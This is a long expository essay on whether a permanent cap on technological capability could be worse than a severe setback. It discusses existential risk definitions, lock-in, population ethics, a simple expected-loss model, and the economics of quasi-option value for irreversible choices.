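# Permanent Caps on Technological Capability: Irreversibility, Lock-in and the Value of Keeping Expansion Possible

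## What is a cap on capability, and how does it differ from a delay or a setback?

A cap on capability is an enforced ceiling on what a civilisation can do with its knowledge, technology and resources. It may cover technology in general or a single technology, and it may last a few years or for ever. People who write about the long-term future disagree about permanent caps. Some think a permanent cap could be worse than a terrible disaster, because the survivors of a disaster can rebuild, while a permanent cap rules out every future that requires more capability than it allows. Others reply that going ahead with certain technologies could rule out just as many futures. The dispute draws on moral philosophy, the economics of irreversible choices, and the history of attempts to hold technology back.

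Three imagined histories help distinguish a cap from a delay or a setback. Each begins with a civilisation at our present level that, left to itself, would have cheap fusion power and towns on Mars in two hundred years.

In one history, a war kills a third of humanity and wrecks most of its industry. The survivors need a century to recover fully, and then research resumes. Humanity develops fusion power and reaches Mars after three hundred years.

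In another, there is no war, but research is slow because money is short, regulators are careful, and a few key discoveries come late. Fusion and Mars again take three hundred years.

In the last case, the world's governments agree to go no further than today's technology and set up an inspectorate strong enough to enforce this. Nobody ever lifts the rule. People may live well under it for a very long time, since the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years. But no one builds a fusion plant or leaves for Mars.

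The war is a *setback*, a loss of people, wealth or capability from which recovery is possible. Slow research is a *delay*, meaning the same capability arrives later. The governments' rule is a *permanent cap*, one that nobody ever lifts, either by design or because lifting it became impossible. A *temporary cap* is meant to end on a set date or when stated conditions are met.

Let c(t) be capability in year t on the undisturbed path. A delay of d years replaces c(t) with c(t − d), the same curve moved to the right. A cap at level K leaves c(t) unchanged until it reaches K, then holds it there. Once someone lifts a temporary cap, capability starts to climb again and the only lasting effect is a delay, but a cap intended to be temporary is permanent if nobody ever lifts it.

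A technology can be delayed without a cap. Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors did not invest in mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

The effect of a delay depends on whether it also changes when civilisation ends, a question Ord raises in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. If an asteroid will end civilisation in a fixed year, a century's delay means that civilisation loses its last and most advanced century. If civilisation will instead be destroyed by a weapon it invents, the same delay also postpones its end.

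Capability means what a civilisation *could* do, whether or not it does it. A country that knows how to build nuclear weapons but chooses not to still has the capability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *technological maturity* for capabilities close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved. A civilisation at technological maturity would also stop advancing, but only because little would be left to invent.

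Capability is also different from value. Ord draws the future as a curve with value on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the value of a change is the area between the old curve and the new one. A cap is by definition a flat line on a graph of capability, but its effect on the graph of value is an open question. Life could keep improving under a cap if people learned to govern themselves better, and it could get worse without one.

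### Where the debate began

The current debate goes back to "Why the future doesn't need us", an essay in *Wired* by the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000). Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics would produce self-replicating dangers that nobody could recall. He rejected two ways out. Emigrating into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might well follow those who left. Defensive shields, such as the nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that Eric Drexler had proposed, might attack the biosphere themselves. Joy instead proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, along with the 1972 and 1993 conventions on biological and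 chemical weapons. He granted that verification would be hard, since the new technologies were mostly commercial, and that inspection on the necessary scale would reduce people's privacy and freedom of action.

Two years later, Bostrom (2002) raised nearly the opposite worry in *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible but, in his terms, endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He reserved the term *existential risk* for threats that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers worlds where nobody dies early. One of his examples, from the second of four classes of existential risk, is a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate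 the world, secures its government against revolt through surveillance or mind control, and permanently stops technological progress. Bostrom thought outcomes in this class were much less probable than sudden extinction, and he advised against letting them dominate people's thinking at the time.

### Four features of a cap

Joy's relinquishment and Bostrom's world government are both caps but have little else in common. A proper description of any cap has to say what it limits, how high it is set, how long it lasts, and who can lift it.

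Bostrom himself recommended a cap in the same paper. It concerns the general assembler, a machine that can construct a wide range of objects atom by atom. If a laboratory built one before any defence existed against the self-replicating devices it could make, he would have states restrict the uses of assemblers until reliable defences were in place, with close monitoring and, if necessary, force. Maas lists a historical case, a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a study of how advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, recounts how the ban gave way after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The Japanese government took up guns again, presumably because it feared a fight with well-armed foreigners.

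| Cap | What it limits | Height of the ceiling | Duration | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy's relinquishment | Parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | Just short of whatever is too dangerous | No stated end | Left open |
| Bostrom's limits on assemblers | Uses of one machine | Safe uses only | Until defences exist | The states that enforce it |
| Bostrom's static world government | Technological progress in general | The level at the takeover | Permanent | Only the government itself |
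| Tokugawa firearms ban | One weapon, in one country | Almost no guns in use | About 250 years, as it turned out | The government that imposed it |

Neither Japan's ban nor the static world government's cap has an end date, and only the rulers can lift either one. But a foreign fleet could give the shogun's government a reason to change its mind, whereas a world government has no foreign powers to pressure it. The fourth feature therefore covers both who has the legal authority to lift a cap and whether anything is likely to make them use it.

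A limit on speed delays growth without setting a ceiling, though people sometimes call it a cap. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years and grows a thousandfold in about 234. At 1 per cent, it needs about 70 years to double and 694 to grow a thousandfold. The slower economy still reaches every level that the faster one reaches, but the delay is longer for higher levels, at about 46 years for the first doubling and 460 years for thousandfold growth.

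Changing the order in which technologies arrive doesn't cap capability either, because the slowed technology can still arrive eventually. Bostrom doubted that a ban could fully prevent the development of a commercially attractive technology, and he proposed what he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines should come before engineered viruses.

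A ban on one dangerous technology is a real cap, though usually a narrow one. A world that never builds a ten-gigaton bomb (Edward Teller once had plans for one, according to Maas) gives up almost nothing else. How narrow the ban is depends on how much other work needs the banned technology. Bostrom expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, to greatly speed up nanotechnology and to help with a broad range of threats. If he was right, a permanent ban on superintelligence would limit much besides AI, even though it formally covered only one technology. Maas uses "delay" for slowing a technology down and "restraint" for a decision to withhold it indefinitely.

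Bostrom also describes a plateau that nobody imposes, which he calls technological arrest. The step to a much more advanced civilisation might prove too difficult for people ever to take. To those living through it, this could look exactly like a permanent cap, but nobody would be enforcing it, so there would be no decision to judge or rule to lift.

### Existential catastrophe and irreversibility

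Later writers defined the event itself rather than the risk. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why "potential" is the difficult word in that definition.

Greaves concludes that humanity's potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If potential were instead the best future still possible, almost nothing could destroy it, because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. Greaves also gives a less fanciful case, in which a totalitarian government takes over the world with technology that will very probably keep it in power until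 humanity dies out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before, but Greaves still counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe because it shifts so much probability from far better futures to far worse ones. If a free future is worth 100 and the dictatorship 0, expected value after the takeover is 1, although the best possible future is still worth 100.

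Whether a permanent cap counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Bostrom remarked that, under his, a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself count as an existential disaster, so a permanent cap would count too. On Greaves's reading, a permanent cap is an existential catastrophe only if the futures above the ceiling were, on balance, likely to be much better than life below it. Someone who expects those futures to be mostly terrible can accept her definition and deny that the cap is a catastrophe.

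Only hindsight can confirm that a cap is permanent. Greaves points out that a person speaking just after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it would last. The same is true of a person speaking just after the signing of a treaty that caps technology. At that point, people can only estimate the chance that anyone will ever lift the cap.

Something is *irreversible* if it is impossible to undo, or so difficult or harmful to undo that nobody will. Nobody can raise the dead or unburn oil, and Bostrom suggests that a collapsed civilisation might never recover if its predecessors had already used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easy to reach. In that case, the apparent setback would be an existential catastrophe. The people in charge could repeal a law quickly, but if they never want to, or if repeal would mean a war that nobody is willing to fight, the law lasts just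 as long as if repeal were impossible.

Most caps would start out as limits that people could lift but do not, and they could become irreversible over time. The engineers who knew how to go further grow old, and their skills may die with them. Over much longer spans, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe, an institution that halted technological progress too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the planet's end.

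### Lock-in

*Lock-in* is the broader idea, and its everyday meaning is misleading here. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that would be assigned by an imaginary observer who knows far more than we do and has watched millions of civilisations like ours, so lock-in can happen without anyone noticing.

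Extinction is their plainest example, but their other example is more instructive. Suppose that many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions, and that after a while they can never again act together. Each group goes on changing, perhaps faster than before, and none of them faces a ceiling. But this rules out every future in which humanity makes decisions as a whole, so fewer outcomes remain likely for one feature of the world.

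A permanent cap would lock in the level of capability, whereas *value lock-in* concerns the values held by those with power. Under one definition, global value lock-in means that all powerful actors end up with values from a much reduced subset of the earlier possibilities, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. A civilisation could lock in its values and still expand for millions of years. A permanent cap, meanwhile, might leave religion, politics and art as unsettled as ever. The definition of value lock-in does not specify how it might come about, for instance through AI systems that never age or drift.

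*AGI and Lock-in* contrasts this with an earlier definition of Ord's, on which lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". That wording leaves unclear for whom the change must be impossible. An official who dislikes some change, or an AI system built to dislike it, may be able to make the change and yet be certain not to. Defining lock-in by likely outcomes avoids this problem. However, as *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges, its definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first guess from one that thought for centuries, remains open to argument, and is unlikely to change its mind only because it has already heard most of the arguments. Lock-in is also not always bad under this definition. Securing basic human rights for a very long time would count as lock-in, and some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking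 hold later.

### The claim in dispute

The debate centres on the claim that, when it is uncertain whether expansion would turn out well, a choice that leaves expansion possible is better than one that rules it out. *Expansion* means growth in capability or in the resources a civilisation commands, including the settlement of space.

The claim does not recommend haste, or even expansion. A civilisation that grows at 1 per cent a year leaves expansion possible, and so does one that stops for fifty years and then reconsiders. A ban on a single technology may or may not leave expansion possible, depending on how much else it restricts. Whether a temporary cap does so depends on how likely somebody is to lift it if lifting it would be good.

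## Why might a permanent cap be worse than a severe setback?

The argument that a permanent cap could be worse than a disaster that kills people, even if the cap hurts no one, goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most of them to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

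With a population of eight billion, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second only 80 million more. If Parfit was right that the second war is much worse, the main reason must be that it leaves no survivors to rebuild and have descendants, rather than the extra deaths. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and Parfit reckoned that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years.

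A permanent cap could take away part of humanity's future without killing anyone. But the billion years Parfit describes would be spent on Earth, and a capped civilisation could live through all of them. Anyone who thinks a cap is nearly as bad as extinction therefore has to show that most of the future's value depends on technology that the cap rules out.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him about the wars, but they would probably disagree about a cap. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, so they would think a cap terrible if growth would have multiplied the number of happy people. The other group cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and believes the highest achievements are still to come. A cap would hold back any science that needs new instruments, but people could still write better novels and make fairer laws. Parfit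 thought non-religious ethics might progress the most because it was the least advanced of these subjects, and philosophers can work on it without new technology.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) extends Parfit's reasoning to catastrophes that humanity survives. It starts from a simplified theory of value in which a person's life usually has significant positive value and two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. In this theory, a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists.

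He then grades risks by probability, scope and severity. An existential risk has the widest scope, since it affects nearly all future generations, and a severity he calls "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life. A comfortable capped world is crushing only compared with what people could have had, but Bostrom makes that comparison because his definition counts lost potential as well as death.

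He sorts existential risks into four classes, which turn on whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A nuclear war kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A world government blocks new technology for good |
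| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its value and cannot be put right | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | A hostile alien civilisation destroys ours |

Permanent stagnation takes three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, civilisation loses much of its present capability and never regains it. In recurrent collapse, it repeatedly rebuilds and falls until humanity dies out. In a plateau, progress levels off far below technological maturity, perhaps somewhat above today's level. Bostrom's example of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, like the static world government in his 2002 paper.

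Bostrom defines stagnation descriptively, so it does not depend on the regime's motives or its subjects' happiness. If a kind government kept everyone healthy and content for a billion years with today's technology, that would still be permanent stagnation.

Bostrom argues that a permanent cap would be bad because a mature civilisation could create far more value from the same matter and energy, and could gather far more of both by settling space. The future may be extremely long, so even a modest inefficiency would add up to a huge loss. He concludes that stagnation is of "comparable seriousness" to extinction.

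His rule of thumb, which he calls *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. By that standard, the outcome is OK if a war kills billions of people and the world then recovers fully, but not if the world lives in peace under a permanent cap.

### The size of the future

Bostrom supports the argument with estimates of how many lives the future could hold. The last column below divides the Earth-only estimate by each of the others to show what fraction of those lives would still be possible if humanity never settled anywhere else.

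| Future | Bostrom's minimum | Main assumptions | Share left if humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth only | 10¹⁶ lives, or 10¹⁸ years of life | A billion people at a time, for a billion years | All of it |
| People throughout reachable space | 10³⁴ years of life | One habitable planet per thousand stars, each supporting a billion people for a billion years | 1 part in 10¹⁶ |
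| Minds running on computers | 10⁵⁴ years of life | A star can power 10⁴² operations a second, a human brain performs 10¹⁷, and stars last five billion years on average | 1 part in 10³⁶ |

Bostrom's smallest estimate, 10¹⁶ future lives, is enough for his argument about extinction. Cutting the risk of losing that many lives by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. The estimate gives much less support to an argument about caps. A capped civilisation that sustains a population of a billion on Earth for a billion years loses none of those lives, only whatever would have made them better, such as cures for diseases that today's medicine cannot treat.

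So the case that a cap is nearly as bad as extinction rests on the two larger estimates, and both assume technology that nobody has built. Bostrom grants that several of his figures are debatable, but argues that an error of a few orders of magnitude hardly matters when the totals are this large. That is a fair answer to doubts about how many planets are habitable, but it doesn't help if simulated brains turn out not to be conscious, because the largest estimate would then contain no lives.

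### A cap and a setback in numbers

The comparison needs three quantities. Let f be the share of attainable value that a cap forgoes if nobody ever lifts it, and let r be the chance that somebody does lift it if lifting it would be good. The expected loss from the cap is then (1 − r)f. Let n be the chance that civilisation never recovers from a setback, and suppose that a failed recovery loses everything attainable, so that the expected loss from the setback is n. If we ignore short-term harm and the cost of delay, the cap is worse when

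(1 − r)f > n.

Suppose a cap would forgo nine-tenths of attainable value (f = 0.9) and a setback has a one in ten chance of being final (n = 0.1). If r is 0.7, the cap's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, nearly three times the setback's 0.1. If r is 0.95, the cap's expected loss is only 0.045, so the setback is worse. The two losses are equal when r = 1 − n/f, or about 0.89. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured f, n or r for civilisation as a whole.

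The value of n does not depend on how long recovery takes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation could fail, treats a long collapse as recoverable so long as societies can regain the capacities they need for a viable future. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, and thinks that anyone who predicts otherwise should explain what would stop them. He suggests that the loss of a critical resource could do so, as could a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation and that nobody can erase.

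Worse disasters presumably have a higher n, and for Parfit's second war it is 1. If a setback had an even chance of being final, the cap with r = 0.7 would be the better option (0.27 against 0.5). The formula therefore supports preferring a setback to a cap only when recovery is likely, and it gives no reason to risk extinction to escape a cap.

The comparison also counts a failed recovery as a greater loss than a permanent cap. But survivors who never rebuilt industry might still live decent lives for millions of years. If nearly all the attainable value lies in space, a failed recovery and a permanent cap both lose nearly all of it, and f drops out of the comparison. The cap is then worse whenever 1 − r is greater than n, meaning that the cap is more likely than the setback to be permanent.

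Bostrom observes that the longer a plateau has to last, the more likely it is that something ends it, which counts in favour of a high r. But a plateau can end in collapse or extinction as well as in renewed technological progress.

### The rocket, and the danger of standing still

Bostrom illustrates the downward break with a rocket. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time or coast in space for a very long time, but in mid-air it is burning fuel that will soon run out. The crew could throttle back until the rocket just hovers, which would use less fuel and keep it in one place for longer, but it would still crash. Bostrom thinks they should instead burn fuel fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity, and that humanity is in a similar position.

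In Bostrom's rocket analogy, a civilisation under a permanent cap is the hovering rocket. The analogy works only if that civilisation depends on a limited supply of something, as the rocket depends on fuel. A defender of caps could reply that a society running on sunlight and recycled metal is more like a rocket back on the launch pad. The analogy also doesn't imply that technology should advance as fast as possible. Bostrom says that the shortest path to technological maturity may not be the best one, and that the problem of minimising existential risk, unlike that of how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, has no known solution.

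A permanent cap could leave a civilisation exposed to dangers it can never outgrow. Bostrom gives several reasons why a mature civilisation would be safer than ours. Once it had self-sustaining colonies in space, no disaster on a single planet could kill everyone. It would also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice on how to avoid the remaining risks. A civilisation capped at today's level would have none of these protections, and would probably die with the Earth's biosphere as the Sun grew brighter.

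Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model of risk and growth, as Goff describes it in *Scale and Existential Risk*, distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk lasts as long as civilisation stays at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes with inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established. If there are only state risks, and they fall towards zero as technology advances, faster progress lowers the total risk because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. A permanently capped civilisation spends all its remaining time at one level, and if the yearly risk there stays above some fixed amount, however small, catastrophe is certain in the long run. The model treats technology as a single quantity, so it cannot represent a cap on one dangerous invention.

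Exposure of this kind also lowers r, because people have to survive long enough to lift the cap. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) give a best guess of between 0 and 0.05 per cent per century for the risk of extinction from natural causes. At the upper figure, if the chance that somebody lifts the cap is 0.1 per cent per century, the chance that this happens before extinction is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05), or two in three. If nuclear weapons and other existing dangers raised the risk of extinction to 1 per cent per century, the chance of lifting the cap first would fall to one in eleven.

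Continuing to develop technology has its own dangers, which look much larger than those of a cap in the near term. Bostrom believes that most existential risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity, especially technological breakthroughs, and he reports typical estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century. At 0.05 per cent a century, natural risk would take about 32,000 years to add up to 15 per cent. A cap that removed the dangers of new technology could therefore make civilisation safer for many thousands of years. It would be less safe only over the very long run, which is the period that matters most in Bostrom's argument.

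### Do people who may never exist count?

Nearly all the loss in Bostrom's argument falls on people who would never be born. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and someone who never exists is not worse off. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) discuss two philosophers, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who deny that the absence of future lives is part of what makes causing human extinction wrong. If they are right, the same should be true of a cap.

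A permanent cap would also change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people would exist. People born under the cap could not complain that they would have been better off without it, because without it they would not have been born. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem.

How much the deaths in a setback matter depends on whose lives count. We can include those deaths by adding a term h for the immediate harm, as a share of attainable value, so that the cap is worse when (1 − r)f > n + h. If all possible lives count equally, h is negligible, because the 7.9 billion deaths in Parfit's first war are less than a millionth of even the smallest estimate of future lives, 10¹⁶. If only people now alive count, those deaths are almost all of the loss.

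Existing people have something to lose from a cap. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom noted that if what matters is giving people now alive the chance of much longer and better lives, even an eighty-year delay would be a major existential risk. This shows that a cap can be bad on a person-affecting view, but not that it is worse than a severe setback. Someone killed in the setback loses everything the cap would have denied them, plus the rest of their ordinary life.

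A better reply challenges the view that happy future lives add no value. If that view were right, everyone alive today could agree to have no children and use up the planet's resources, and there would be nothing to regret so long as they enjoyed themselves slightly more. Few people can accept that. Parfit thought there must be an objection to policies that have clearly bad effects in the distant future, even when they are worse for nobody, though he admitted he had not found the principle behind it. Beard and Kaczmarek question what Finneron-Burns and Frick assume about merely possible people.

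On Bostrom's larger estimates, there could be so many future people that they outweigh the present population even if each one counts for much less than a person alive today. To reject his conclusion about the deaths, one has to give possible people almost no weight or deny that their interests can be added together.

### Does value keep growing with resources?

Bostrom's theory of value implies that a galaxy of happy people is worth vastly more than a planet of them. Other theories limit how good things can get. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) is an essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future. It tests these theories on what it calls common-sense utopia, a future in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, while science continues to advance.

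In the essay's illustrative figures, common-sense utopia has 0.0001 of the value of the best feasible future if value is unbounded, and 0.8 if it is bounded. If we use common-sense utopia as a generous stand-in for life under a cap, f is 0.9999 on the unbounded view and 0.2 on the bounded view. With r = 0.7 and n = 0.1, the cap loses 0.30 on the unbounded view and is clearly worse than the setback. On the bounded view, it loses 0.06 and is better than the setback.

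Forethought has a reply for people who prefer bounded theories. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which is probably enormous and contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a small change, so the theory works in practice as if value kept growing with resources. Avoiding this result would require limiting the value of humanity's own contribution, which seems arbitrary and conflicts with plausible principles for ranking gambles.

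Parfit also objected that it is absurd to limit the value of more happiness without also limiting the badness of more suffering. But Forethought shows that theories that tally good and bad separately can also count against expansion. If one star system is enough to bring the value of good things, or the badness of bad ones, halfway to its limit, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars misses most of the attainable value if even one of those systems is full of misery. Someone who held such a theory might well prefer a small, capped civilisation in which nobody suffers.

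Forethought averages one unbounded theory and two bounded ones, weighted equally, and gets 0.533 for common-sense utopia. That makes f about 0.47, and with r = 0.7 the cap is again worse than the setback, by 0.14 to 0.1. But this average assumes that the same amount is at stake between extinction and the best future under all three theories. The essay calls that assumption arbitrary and shows that other ways of putting the theories on one scale can reverse which options look best.

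Life under a cap need not be bleak, even if f is large. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our own world, with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, though it would hardly be barren.

### Is the future good on balance?

Everything so far assumes that what lies above the ceiling is worth having. If it is bad on balance, f is negative and a cap cannot be worse than a setback, whatever the values of r and n.

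People who give suffering much more weight than happiness have reason to expect expansion into space to do more harm than good. Even a tiny proportion of miserable lives would add up to an immense amount of suffering across billions of galaxies. Forethought notes that on some suffering-focused and environmentalist views, any widespread settlement of other star systems might be a moral catastrophe, and the best outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature reserve.

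One reply is that a cap would also preserve suffering. According to Forethought, farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery, and countless wild animals suffer without human involvement. Bostrom notes that a more capable civilisation might be able to help wild animals, and suggests that a technologically mature one that failed to do so might count as a flawed realisation. This reply is strong only if civilisations that become more capable also become willing to use their capability kindly. There is some reason to doubt that they would, since richer societies have used better technology to confine more animals on farms.

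People can doubt this premise without holding an unusual moral theory. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the series that includes Forethought's essay, objects to a model in which the value of the future cannot fall below zero, because we could easily produce futures worse than nothing. Suppose life under a cap is worth 1, and expansion is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. The cap is then better, but if the chance of the good outcome rises from 50 to 51 per cent, expansion is better. When the stakes above the cap are large in both directions, which option is better depends on small differences in probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

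### The criticism of techno-utopianism

Cremer and Kemp object to the whole framework. They argue that the study of existential risk developed around what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that exploring ways of living beyond the human is valuable. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize total well-being. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, the best choice is the one with the best expected effects on the far future.

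Cremer and Kemp's most telling example is a capped world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major new technology. Bostrom's definition puts this future in the same category as extinction by nuclear war, but Cremer and Kemp think few people would regard the two as morally equivalent. They add that fewer than a quarter of the philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, and that total utilitarians must be rarer still. Some people want the capped world. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. asked why we can't accept the human condition as it is, with ordinary lifespans and no superhuman AI, for as long as the species lasts. H.F. later added that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic, but that doesn't mean such a world would be bad.

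Surveys suggest that the public is less settled than this criticism implies. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave members of the British public Parfit's comparison, with 80 per cent dead instead of 99. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, 23 per cent thought the greater difference was between near-extinction and extinction. In another group, told that survival would lead to a very long and much better future, the figure was 77 per cent. Many people apparently care about losing a wonderful future once they believe in it. But the survey was about extinction, so it does not show how the same people would judge a peaceful cap.

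The reasons people give for fearing extinction do not fit a cap well either. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that about two-thirds of its American and Chinese respondents thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. A cap stops progress without erasing what people have achieved, and it need not cause anyone pain. Only the duty to future generations clearly applies, and people disagree about whether it includes a duty to let them become more capable than we are.

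Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular theory may still be true. Bostrom's defence is that many other moral outlooks also give us reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that deserves our loyalty, and he mentions duties to hand on what our ancestors left us. He also argues that we should keep our options open because we may be wrong about what is valuable. Adams includes the endless search for scientific knowledge in the shared project, which gives some reason to oppose a cap. But he also includes justice, art and the continuity of human traditions, all of which could flourish under a cap. These outlooks therefore support Bostrom's view of extinction much more strongly than his view of plateauing.

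Cremer and Kemp also make a practical objection. If failing to develop technology is itself an existential catastrophe, they argue, then bans and moratoriums seem to add to existential risk, even though most of that risk comes from new technology. But under Bostrom's definition, failing to develop technology is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never reaches technological maturity, and he regards even a delay of several million years as comparatively brief. His argument therefore allows for a very long moratorium, provided that someone eventually lifts it.

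## What is it worth to keep a choice open?

A reversible moratorium leaves the decision about expansion to people who may know more than we do. Economists learned how to value a postponed decision partly by debating a proposal to dam the Snake River in Idaho. The proposal passed a standard cost-benefit analysis, even one that allowed for uncertainty. As Costello and Kolstad (2015) recount in *Mining and Quasi-Option Value*, the dam would have destroyed a wild river for centuries, yet this seemed to make no difference to the result. The analysis appeared to leave out a disadvantage of irreversible actions.

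In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher identified the extra value of not acting irreversibly now, which comes from being able to learn first and choose afterwards. They called it *quasi-option value*. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

### Wild land that can be developed only once

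Suppose someone owns some wild land and has two chances to develop it, one now and one later. If she develops it now, it stays developed. She knows what development would earn today, but not what the wild land will be worth in future, since one of its plants might turn out to have a medical use. She will know by the time of her second chance.

A simple cost-benefit analysis replaces each unknown future value with its average and picks the use with the higher total. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) conceded that this might seem irrational, but said that generations of analysts had done it, himself included. The method undervalues waiting because it ignores that a landowner can act on what she learns later. If she waits, she can keep the land wild should it prove valuable that way, or develop it if not. Developing now commits her to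 that use whatever she learns.

Let W₀ be what the land will yield in the later period if it is wild, and W₁ what it will yield if it is developed. Writing E for the average over everything that might happen, the quasi-option value is

E[max(W₀, W₁)] − max(E[W₀], E[W₁]).

The first term is the owner's average return if she sees both values and then picks the better use. The second is her return if she has to pick one use in advance. She can always ignore the news and make the choice she would have made anyway, so the difference is never negative. (Mathematicians know this as a case of Jensen's inequality.)

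The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions that the result requires: irreversibility, uncertainty and the chance to learn before the later choice. If the owner could restore the wild land perfectly and for free, she could develop it now and change her mind. If she already knew what it would be worth, she would have no reason to wait. And if she would learn nothing by waiting, she would choose later using the same average values as now.

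Waiting would raise the owner's average return even if she didn't mind risk. The "quasi" in "quasi-option value" distinguishes it from the older idea of option value, which the economist Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964 for cases where people are unsure whether they will want to use something like a park. Weisbrod's option value depends on people's attitudes to risk and can be negative.

One example is a wild relative of maize that botanists found in a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico. The area was due for development, according to Fisher and Krutilla (1983) in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*. The plant grows back every year without replanting, so a successful cross with ordinary maize could save farmers a great deal. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, asked what it would have been worth to keep the choice open before anyone knew of the plant. They assumed a one in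 four chance that preservation would bring any benefit, with a best case of $6.82 billion. The expected future benefits were much higher for development, at $3.111 billion, than for preservation, at $0.763 billion.

Even so, the option value came to $328 million. Someone who compared averages would develop the land if doing so brought even a dollar more in the current period than preserving it, while someone who allowed for learning would require at least $328 million more. The figures are partly invented, as the paper makes clear, but they show that a choice can be worth keeping open even when one option looks four times as good as the other.

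Irreversibility means development must offer a larger gain to be justified, but it doesn't rule development out. If the land would earn an extra billion dollars at once, the owner should develop it. The economist A. Myrick Freeman once argued that quasi-option value could be negative. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains that he mistakenly confused the value of learning with the overall advantage of preservation. Learning never has negative value in this model, but preservation can still be the wrong choice.

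It is less clear how large quasi-option value tends to be. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa suggested that it can be large, though only 158 people responded. The compensation they wanted for giving up a year in which to learn more came to over 75 per cent of what they would pay on average for the clean-up.

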